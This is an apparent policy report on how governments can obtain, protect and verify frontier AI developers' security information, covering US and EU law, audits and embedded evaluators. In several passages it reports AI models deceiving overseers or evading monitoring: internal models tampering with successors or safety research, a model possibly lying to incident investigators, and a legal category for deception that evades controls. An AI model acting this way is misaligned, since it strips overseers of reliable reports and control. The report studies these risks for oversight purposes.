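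Commercial embarrassment alone doesn't justify secrecy. Charnock and colleagues warn, however, that a lab under pressure to publish its failings may avoid looking for them. This is a good reason to let a lab report a weakness privately and fix it before the public hears about it, but not to keep it secret permanently.

The reason for keeping a fact confidential can change over time. Details of a failed penetration test are useful to attackers until the developer repairs the flaws, and after that they are mostly embarrassing. An official can therefore ask the developer to give a reason and an end date for each passage it wants kept confidential.

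### What American law protects

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a company. For decades, courts mostly asked whether releasing the information would cause the company substantial competitive harm or make such information harder for the government to get. The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019, in a case about individual stores' food stamp sales. It held that information is confidential at least where the owner keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy.

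The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that the Court left open whether information needs a government assurance of privacy to count as confidential. The Department's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information* lists three questions for agencies: whether the company normally keeps the information private, whether the government promised confidentiality, and, if it made no promise, whether the government indicated that it would publish the information. If the government was silent, information that the company normally keeps private still counts as confidential. A developer would be safer getting a written assurance before it sends anything.

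Because the 2019 test doesn't require competitive harm, the exemption can cover a fact that is merely embarrassing. A 2016 amendment also requires an agency to foresee some harm from release before it withholds a record, but lower courts have disagreed about what counts as harm under this exemption. The exemption applies only to requests from the public, so an agency can't use it to refuse Congress, and it doesn't protect records from hackers.

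CISA's programme for protected critical infrastructure information offers more protection. The Department of Homeland Security sets out the rules in *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (2024). Agencies can't release protected information under federal or state disclosure laws, and nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. A regulator needs written consent from both the company and the programme's manager to use it for other regulatory purposes. A federal employee who knowingly leaks it faces a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal.

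For information to qualify, a company has to send it to the programme's office or to a federal employee the programme's manager has appointed to receive it. The company must also ask for protection in writing and certify that the information isn't normally public. The information is protected from the moment the office receives it, while officials decide whether it qualifies. A lab that emailed the same document to CAISI or the NSA would probably get none of these protections.

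It is also unclear whether a frontier lab counts as critical infrastructure, which the rules define as systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. A lab whose models help run hospitals might argue that it does. But information about preventing theft fits the definition less well than information about preventing an outage, because a thief who copied the weights would leave the lab's own systems working. A lab can ask the office before submitting anything, which CISA encourages.

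The protection has exceptions. Officials may give the information to Congress, the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor) and the department's inspector general, and may disclose it for a criminal investigation. According to CISA's *PCII Program Frequently Asked Questions*, a voluntary submission must not take the place of one that regulation requires. The programme also doesn't stop another authority from getting the same facts independently under its own powers.

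### A sharing law with a week left to run

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency, protects companies that exchange warnings about attacks. The law firm Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists the main protections. Companies can share such information with each other without breaking antitrust law, and what they share with the government is exempt from freedom of information laws. Sharing doesn't waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection, and federal agencies may use what they receive only for cybersecurity purposes.

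The law firm Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) explains that the Act applies to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator can be a software flaw or a method of getting past a security control. The terms would cover a lab's warning that someone had tried to move large amounts of data to a particular address. They don't obviously cover the security team's budget or the number of employees who can copy the weights. The Act is therefore better suited to threat intelligence than to a general account of how a lab protects itself.

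Companies also can't be sure how long the protections will last. The Act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November, let it lapse again at the end of January 2026, and renewed it a few days later. The February renewal applied retroactively to the original expiry, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A stopgap spending law then extended the Act to 11 December. Retroactive cover helps a company that shared information during a gap, but its lawyers couldn't have known at the time that Congress would provide it.

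The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. The Senate hadn't begun debating its version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has held up a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). In late November the White House was already asking for exceptions in another stopgap, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. Another short extension looks likely, but on 4 December the Act had only a week left.

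### Classification and the EU's Article 78

Classification is the strictest form of secrecy, but the US government can't classify a developer's files just because they are sensitive. Under Executive Order 13526, the main order on the subject since 2009, it can classify only information that it owns, controls or has commissioned. This would cover the NSA's cyber benchmark and the agency's findings about a model, but not normally a list that a lab made for its own use. The order also forbids officials from classifying information to hide a violation of law or to prevent embarrassment, including a company's.

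Classification can also stop a useful finding from reaching the people who need it. If a government tester discovers a flaw in a lab's network and classifies the report, the lab's engineers can't read it without a security clearance. Many AI researchers are foreign nationals, who generally can't get one. The tester might instead give the lab an unclassified description of the flaw and classify only how the government found it.

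In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and anyone else who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Unlike the American protections, the article covers answers that the Commission compels as well as those a company volunteers.

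Article 78 doesn't stop the Commission from using a company's answers to fine it. The Commission may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under agreements that guarantee "adequate" confidentiality, a term as vague here as in the developer's own security duty under Article 55. An American developer might worry about this sharing, or about who in Brussels can see its information.

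### The government as a risk

Government files describing several labs' defences are a more attractive target than any one lab's own files. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but warned the plants that they might have accessed the documents. CISA's legal authority to collect these documents had lapsed six months earlier. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email account of the US commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI.

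Deleting what the agency no longer needs would limit the damage from such a breach. Officials can also ask the agency the same questions they ask the lab, such as how many people can open the file and how the agency would notice if someone copied it. If the agency can't answer, it isn't ready to hold a list of a developer's unrepaired flaws.

Developers also have to consider what the government might do with the information, because it can be their customer, regulator and opponent at once. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Commerce Department tests models through CAISI and also runs export controls, which it briefly placed on two Anthropic models in June 2026. A lab that told CAISI its weights were poorly protected could be giving the same department an argument for new controls. There is no public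 evidence that this has happened, but the possibility might lead a cautious company to say less.

A written limit on who may use the information, and for what, would address part of this concern. Executive Order 14409 calls for "appropriate" confidentiality, use and nondisclosure requirements when a developer gives the government a model, but those requirements aren't public. A clearer agreement would name the offices that may read each document and require the company's consent before anyone passes it on. It would also set out what happens if a court, Congress or a criminal investigator asks for the document.

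Secrecy can also protect the government from scrutiny. On 20 November 2026, President Trump ordered federal contractors and subcontractors to consult the administration before answering inquiries from Congress, and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged. Companies that don't comply could lose their contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). The White House says it is protecting executive privilege from congressional overreach. The order applies to all contractors, presumably including any AI developer with a federal contract. If a congressional committee asked such a company about an escaped agent, the executive branch might help shape the answer.

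### Ways to share less and still learn enough

Tiered disclosure gives readers only the detail they need. The public gets a short account, a regulator gets figures and deadlines, and a few specialists see the raw records. This works only if somebody decides in advance which facts belong in which tier. Otherwise the company decides case by case, and will probably put the awkward facts in the most restricted tier.

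Reading documents on the developer's premises avoids making another copy. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They note that companies already share secrets under controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers. In the United States, on-site reading also helps protect documents from public disclosure, because the Freedom of Information Act covers only records that an agency has created or obtained. The Act would normally not cover a document that an official reads and leaves with the developer, although it might cover the official's notes.

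The drawback is that the official has nothing to compare with next year's version. One remedy is to record a cryptographic hash of the document, a short string of characters calculated from the file. If the company later changes even one word, the file will produce a different string, but a thief who gets only the string can't recover a long document from it. The company must also promise to keep the original, since a hash is useless if nobody can produce the file. For a fine or a prosecution, the authority will probably still need its own copy.

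Assessors with security clearances can examine everything and report only a conclusion. A regulator might learn, for example, that the protection of the weights meets SL3 at two of a lab's three sites. Clearances also let the government brief assessors on current attackers, so they can test the lab against methods it doesn't know about. But a bare pass can hide how close the lab came to failing. Assessors should also report which systems they examined, what they couldn't see and when the result expires. They become targets too, particularly if one person has seen the defences of several labs.

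Summaries that cover several firms let the public learn about an industry without exposing any one company. Charnock and colleagues report a recent precedent for the access this requires, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

With so few frontier developers, however, an average can reveal one firm's answer. Suppose an authority reports that four firms have an average of 50 people with access to the weights, or 200 in total. The next year it adds a fifth firm and reports an average of 60, or 300 in total. If the first four haven't changed, the fifth must have 100. Publishing ranges, such as "three of the five firms have fewer than 50", reduces this problem. It also gives policymakers a better idea than an average does of whether poor practice is common.

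### An example: who can copy the weights

Suppose a lab allows 18 people to copy its best model's weights and normally requires two of them to approve each copy. In May an outside assessor discovers an emergency account that can skip the approval. All the details in the table are invented.

| Fact | What the public sees | What the regulator sees | What the on-site assessor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
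| People who can copy the weights | "No more than 20" | 14 employees and 4 contractors, at two sites | Their names, accounts and access records |
| Approval rule | "Two people approve each copy, with limited exceptions" | In force since March; 31 requests, of which 3 refused | Each request, and the software settings that enforce the rule |
| Emergency account | After repair, or after 90 days if the lab misses its deadline: "The assessor found a gap", and whether the lab has closed it | That the account exists, how serious the risk is, and the deadline for closing it | The account's name, how it works and the result of trying to use it |
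| Result of the assessment | Its date, its scope and the type of attacker considered | The conclusion and a list of unfixed findings | The full evidence |

The public figure for how many people have access is a ceiling of 20, which matches RAND's SL3 benchmark, so outsiders can compare the two. An exact figure would add little for them, and if it fell from 18 to 17 between two reports, a spy would learn that somebody with access had just left. The regulator needs exact figures to notice a gradual increase. It also needs to know how many of the people with access are contractors, because the lab may not monitor them as closely as its own staff. It doesn't need names, which would be most useful to someone looking for a person to bribe.

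The rule about exceptions keeps developers from using secrecy to justify misleading claims. The lab can leave out how its emergency account works, but it can't tell the public that two people approve every copy, because the account makes that statement false.

Anyone who stole the regulator's file in June would learn that the emergency account existed, though not how to use it. So the regulator should keep this entry on a restricted system and delete the detail once the assessor confirms that the lab has closed the account. It can keep a record of the serious gap and how long the lab took to fix it, since that helps it judge the lab's later promises.

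### Models that developers use only internally

The same approach can reveal something about models the public never sees. Charnock and colleagues focus on models that do privileged work inside a lab, such as writing training code, generating training data or doing safety research. Such a model could tamper with its successor or with the research meant to check it. The researchers also include models that are on sale, because those can do this work too.

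Their proposal divides the information roughly as follows:

| Topic | High-level public account | Details for regulators or trusted outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Broad differences from public models; how the models are related, after a short delay | Exact computing power given to internal models |
| Use | General tasks, such as coding or producing training data | Which training systems the model works on, and how long it works without a person steering it |
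| Safeguards | A general description of monitoring and other protections | How the monitors work and what testing revealed |
| Governance | General rules for staff and how they can raise concerns | Which employees have access, and the details of audits |

They would have each lab report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changes significantly. Waiting for the next public release would miss risks from models that a lab never releases. Large developers already have to give California confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every quarter, and New York's law has a similar requirement. Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs could redact those summaries and publish the rest.

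If a lab won't answer everything, they would start with four questions: how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models, what protections are in place, which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it would respond, and what proportion of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. Only the last requires a number, so the authority should request examples and dates for the other three. None of the four covers who can use or copy the internal models, so an official worried about theft would need to add that.

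Charnock and colleagues think most of the risks of disclosure are manageable, but they don't estimate what the reporting would cost. They also let labs decide what to publish until the risks become clearer, which makes it easy for a lab with weak protections to disclose little. It would be better if the regulator set the default for what labs publish and what they withhold, and labs had to justify each departure from it.

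### Whether secrecy shelters poor practice

Confidentiality can help a developer hide weak security. Brundage and colleagues found that when developers give outside assessors private information, the contracts are usually ad hoc and the public rarely sees the terms. Developers can also heavily influence what the assessors examine, when they examine it and what they publish. A favourable report might therefore leave out the worst finding, and outsiders couldn't tell. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could benefit from more auditing, but the problem would exist whoever did the assessments.

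The main reply is that secrecy makes people more candid. An engineer may describe a serious weakness to an assessor who can't publish it, but say nothing if the description might appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Private access does lead to useful discoveries. Charnock and colleagues cite the case of David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. He could hardly have done this from published documents, but the case doesn't show whether Anthropic would have been less open if it had expected full publication.

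Telling an assessor about a weakness improves security only if the lab then fixes it. Charnock and colleagues argue that finding weaknesses early is ultimately in developers' interest. This is probably true when the fix is easy, but less so when it would delay a release by months while competitors go ahead. In that case, the assessor needs to be able to report the problem to someone who can make the lab act.

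Secrecy is easier to defend when the body receiving the information has power over the developer. The EU AI Office can fine a company whose security is inadequate, even if the public never sees the evidence. CAISI can't. CISA's protected-information programme restricts regulatory use of what a company submits, so a developer could report a serious weakness, leave it unrepaired and face no direct consequence from the disclosure. The restriction may be necessary to get the information at all, but it makes the programme a poor substitute for a regulator.

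Somebody also has to oversee the authority, because an agency that keeps every finding secret can hide its own failure to act. Congress's auditor can see submissions under CISA's programme, and could report the number of serious weaknesses still unfixed after a year without describing any of them. A regulator could publish similar figures and name any lab that misses a repair deadline without a good reason. Naming a lab would reveal to attackers that a weakness exists, so the regulator would first have to consider whether temporary protections make it safe to do so. If they don't, the regulator could tell a legislative committee privately and ask the lab to take the affected system offline until the repair is finished.

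## Check that what the developer says is true

A developer that trusts an authority with its secrets may still give it wrong answers. A few companies might lie, but more often the head of security will describe a control without knowing that it stopped working months ago. Penalties for false answers do little good if nobody can tell which answers are false.

### Five ways of checking

The table compares the main methods, from weakest to strongest. A security audit can combine several of them. In an audit, someone outside the security team checks whether stated measures exist and meet a standard.

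| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Access it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | That a named executive stands behind the claim | Whatever the company doesn't know or won't admit | None | Nobody compares the statement with the facts |
| Document audit | Whether policies, settings and records agree with the claim | Habits that staff never write down | Access lists, logs, change records, past test reports | The company chooses which systems and documents the auditor sees |
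| Interviews and site inspection | Whether staff follow the rules and equipment matches the records | Flaws in the network that nobody has noticed | Staff, buildings and screens | The company picks the interviewees, or tidies up after getting notice |
| Penetration test | Whether a particular team could break in within a set time | Attackers with more time, money or freedom | Permission to attack, and preferably a staff login and design documents | The rules exclude the weakest systems, or the defenders know the date |
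| Assessors stationed inside the company | How controls work over months, including under pressure | Anything outside the agreed scope | Accounts, offices, staff and internal messages | The assessors depend on the company for access or money |

Suppose a lab claims that at most 20 people can copy its best model's weights. In a self-attestation, the lab's head of security signs a statement that this is true. Having to sign may prompt them to check first, but the authority gets no new evidence.

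An access list can omit people who have access. For example, a list of 18 names may seem to confirm the developer's claim even though 12 more engineers know the password to an automatic backup account. An auditor might learn this by interviewing the engineers, particularly if the auditor chooses whom to interview and no manager is in the room.

If the lab knows the date of an inspection, it can remove surplus accounts the week before and restore them the week after. An inspector can catch this by asking for a record of every change in access over the previous three months. The authority can also keep the date secret but vet its inspectors with the lab in advance, so that a spy can't get in by claiming to be an inspector.

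Penetration testers with an ordinary researcher's login might discover that a debugging tool lets them copy the weights. That would disprove the claim, because every researcher has the same tool. If the testers failed, the authority would know only that this team couldn't find a way to copy the weights in the time it had.

Assessors who stay for months could notice, for example, that a developer gives 30 more people temporary access before each major release. A one-week audit would probably miss this. But assessors who work beside staff every day may come to share their assumptions, and they can't easily oppose a developer that controls their passwords.

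The ranking doesn't hold for every question. An assessor working inside a lab to study how its models behave may never examine the systems that store the model weights, so a government would learn more about the risk of theft from a two-week penetration test.

### What nuclear, chemical and health care security taught

A 2025 RAND study by Mitch and colleagues looked for lessons in other American industries that have to meet security standards. It describes seven compliance regimes, although its table lists eight, which cover chemical plants, nuclear reactors, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, cloud services for the government, and two kinds of defence contractor. The researchers also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Few of them worked at AI labs at the time.

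The researchers found too little public data to say which regimes produce the best security. They had better evidence on whether organisations follow the rules, and it strongly suggests that self-attestation is unreliable. In the early years of the US health privacy law, the health department mostly let hospitals and insurers assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic protections for electronic records. The Defense Department also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, but a 2019 audit of a sample found contractors without multifactor authentication. Many contractors must now pass an outside assessment to win contracts.

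Frontier developers have more money and expertise than a small clinic or parts supplier, so they would probably do better on the basics. But they also claim to have much more complicated controls, which are easier to get wrong without noticing.

Audits have failed too. In 2024 the health department's inspector general found that the department's audits were too narrow to assess how well organisations protected electronic records. The number of investigators fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, and at one point there were only 60. The law covers more than a million organisations, or over 16,000 for each of those 60 investigators. An authority for frontier AI would have far fewer companies to examine and could realistically visit all of them every year.

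Nuclear operators have to report performance indicators and any event that could compromise security, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses these reports to concentrate its inspections on plants with repeated or serious problems. An AI regulator could target its inspections in the same way, using figures such as the number of emergency approvals or overdue repairs. The commission also tests security directly. A 2005 law required it to stage mock attacks on power plants at least every three years.

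The chemical programme set 18 goals, such as deterring theft, and let each plant propose how to meet them. This suits an industry whose sites differ, but inspectors have to judge whether each plan is good enough, which takes more skill than following a checklist. Mitch and colleagues also report that the Department of Homeland Security hadn't updated the programme's cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade, and that some plants said the standards no longer applied to them. AI security standards could go out of date much faster. For instance, an auditor who used only RAND's 2024 scale would not check whether a lab could contain its own agents.

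In many of these regimes, auditors also advise companies on how to fix the problems they find. This makes audits more useful to companies, but an auditor who helped design a control has a reason to conclude that it works. It would be safer for one firm to advise the lab and another to audit it.

### Why a general certificate is not enough

If asked for proof, a developer may produce a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. Many technology companies have these. Mitch and colleagues list SOC 2 among the standards that leading labs' security frameworks draw on.

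For a SOC 2 report, a company describes a system and its controls, and an accounting firm examines them against general criteria for security. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certified organisation has shown that it assesses its risks, chooses controls to deal with them and regularly reviews the results.

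Neither standard requires a company to withstand a particular attacker, and the company largely decides which systems the auditor examines. A lab could get a clean report on the service its customers use even if the auditor never examined the research systems that hold its unreleased models. Even if the auditor did examine them, the lab could pass without the measures RAND lists for SL4. Governments can therefore learn very little from the certificate about whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights.

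Certifiers can also miss ordinary flaws. Independent researchers tested scanning tools that certifiers used for the payment card industry's standard and found that some missed known vulnerabilities. As a result, companies with serious unrepaired weaknesses had sometimes received certificates. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are different standards, and their auditors may well do better, but a certifier can follow the procedure and still approve an insecure company.

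A certificate is still some evidence of basic competence. An official offered one should ask which systems it covers, what period the auditor examined and what exceptions the auditor noted.

### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. AALs describe how thoroughly somebody has checked, unlike RAND's security levels, which describe how well a lab protects something. A very thorough audit could conclude that a lab's protection is poor.

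| Level | What the auditors do | What an outsider could conclude | Whether it is possible now |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on the company's information | The system was as described at the time, provided that the company's information was right | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's word and consider risks across the company | The company's wider practices match its claims, provided that it did not set out to deceive the auditors | The authors' near-term goal for the leading developers |
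| AAL-3 | Examine all the relevant systems and processes, taking still less on trust | The claims hold across the company, with few assumptions left | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Check continuously, using methods that resist deception | The company is not deceiving the auditors about anything important | Not yet |

An outsider therefore has to rely on the company's honesty to some extent at every assurance level possible today. An AAL-2 audit could show that a company controls the copies of the weights it has declared, but couldn't rule out hidden copies. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general.

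The researchers want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can be stolen or misbehave before anyone outside has used it. Information security is one of the four areas of risk the audits would cover. Auditors would also state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse automatically when those conditions changed. For example, if an auditor approved how a company protects its model weights at two sites and the company then copied them to a third, the approval would no longer apply. The researchers warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so a yearly audit can't be the only check.

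### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

Illinois has gone further than any other American state. Its Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent third-party audits starting in 2028. An analysis by the law firm Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work as intended.

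An auditor with access to a developer's records could find broken promises that a state attorney general would rarely see from outside. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation GovAI, argues that outside reviews can make developers more likely to follow their frameworks and can reassure people inside and outside the company. But if a framework is vague, a developer could pass its audit every year with defences that any foreign state could break through.

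California has concentrated on the auditors. According to CIO Dive, Senate Bill 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI models comply with state law, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 described a commission that would write the standards and could suspend auditors or remove them from the register. The threat of removal would give auditors a reason not to be lenient, which matters when the company being audited pays them. But a place on the register shows only that an auditor met the conditions for joining, and someone who is excellent at auditing hiring software may know nothing about protecting model weights.

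### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have begun to let outsiders work in their offices. In September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to station independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Both companies also signed the White House accord, which includes a pledge to use an outside auditor or evaluator.

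The companies were slower to agree on what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should publish their main findings without editorial control. But as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over publication, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

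Ten days later Anthropic announced that six people from METR had started work. They can publish without Anthropic's approval. But evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access make narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, among these evaluators.

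OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four outside organisations in its November programme: METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which study risky behaviour in AI models, and Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings. The table compares the broadest arrangement at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI, based on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and press reports.

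| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can use | Agreed models, data and time periods |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Employees whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest others |
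| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information that would be infeasible or risky to share, or that is valuable intellectual property |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can redact narrow categories, and METR can dispute this publicly | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable |

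Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Transluce's assignment lasts only six weeks and covers OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

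OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, as saying that no assessor can see the company's internal Slack messages. This is a serious gap for anyone checking security, because engineers may use Slack to tell each other how to get round an inconvenient control. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

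What the assessors examine is an even bigger limitation. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Nor does any of them focus mainly on protecting model weights from theft. METR's wider remit at Anthropic could include this, but the arrangement has not yet produced a published finding on it. Security might be easier to verify than a model's behaviour. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is hard to be sure test results apply outside the test setting. It is much simpler to check whether an account has permission to copy the weights.

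### What inside access has achieved so far

METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in suggests that long visits are worthwhile. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Under the original plan, they would have worked from a less complete record and might not have known it.

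The same investigation shows how depending on developers for access can affect a report. METR and Redwood said they stood by their findings and that, apart from redactions, they removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged worrying that the report might deter other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and said this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it. An inspector with a legal right to enter wouldn't have this worry. METR and Redwood also used an OpenAI model to help with the investigation, and TNW (2026) reports that they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them, because a version of it took part in the incident.

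Redactions are a problem for readers even when assessors see everything they need. In November METR published a report on how quickly Anthropic's research is accelerating, based on internal data and staff interviews. Anthropic had begun this work before its September promise and treats the two as separate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's statement that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to speed up too.

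McCandlish's argument may justify hiding the details from the public, but not from a government that can protect them. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A public authority could require this before accepting an assessment as evidence.

Assessors also need employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them said they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

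### Whether enough assessors exist

Few people are needed by the standards of other industries. The Commerce Department expected its abandoned reporting rule to cover at most 15 developers. If each needed ten specialists for three months a year, the work would occupy about 38 people full-time. Permanent teams would need more. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of examiners stationed by regulators in large banks, but Krell notes that banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

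Finding people with the right skills is harder. The organisations now working inside the labs mostly know how to test models, while ordinary security auditors may never have seen a training system. Checking protection at SL4 also requires people who can attack as a state would, and many of them work for governments. Developers' conditions could reduce the supply further. One measure under discussion in the negotiations that Reuters described would stop evaluators stationed at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but each lab would need its own team, and no assessor could compare two labs directly.

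A government that requires audits before there are enough auditors may end up with delays or poor audits. Mitch and colleagues report that the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use couldn't keep up with demand, and some agencies used unauthorised services instead. Illinois has given auditors until 2028 to hire and train people, which is sensible but means the law requires no audits for more than a year.

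Independent evaluators may be harder to find than skilled ones. Anthropic pays for the work of the consulting company Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which evaluators said they shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic itself lists independence among the things evaluators need in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and says they shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. Non-profits that raise their own money don't depend on the company's fees, but they still need its permission to enter.

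Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For example, the authority could choose the auditor and recover the cost through a fee on all frontier developers. The companies would still pay, but an auditor wouldn't lose the next contract for reporting bad news.

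The EU already has experts whom the developers didn't choose. According to TNW, its scientific panel of 60 independent experts, set up in June 2026, can issue an alert about a model that poses a specific risk across the EU, and an alert allows the Commission to use its investigative powers. Sixty part-time advisers can't inspect every lab, but they could help the AI Office judge whether an auditor had examined the right systems.

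## Learn from incidents and from people inside the company

Evaluators and auditors mostly see what a developer has agreed to show them. Governments can also learn from incident reports and whistleblowers, which may reveal things a company might prefer to keep to itself. An incident report is a notice to an authority that a breach, theft or loss of control has happened or may have happened. A whistleblower is someone inside the company who reports a danger or a violation of the law without the company's permission. Incident reports usually arrive after something has gone wrong, while a whistleblower can give a warning earlier but often knows only some of the facts.

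### What developers have to report

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of an unreleased model and nobody is hurt. Under California's SB 53, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it. The California Legislature listed four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
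- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to produce this behaviour don't count.

Deception by a model is the only incident on the list that is reportable even if it causes no harm. The New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act repeats the list. A theft of weights is therefore not reportable under either law unless it injures someone, and the injury may come years later and be hard to trace to the theft.

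The EU's rules do cover such a theft. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Breaches include cyberattacks and any access to securely stored weights by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. But companies may disagree about which breaches are serious. *EU AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the reporting criteria among the questions the code leaves open.

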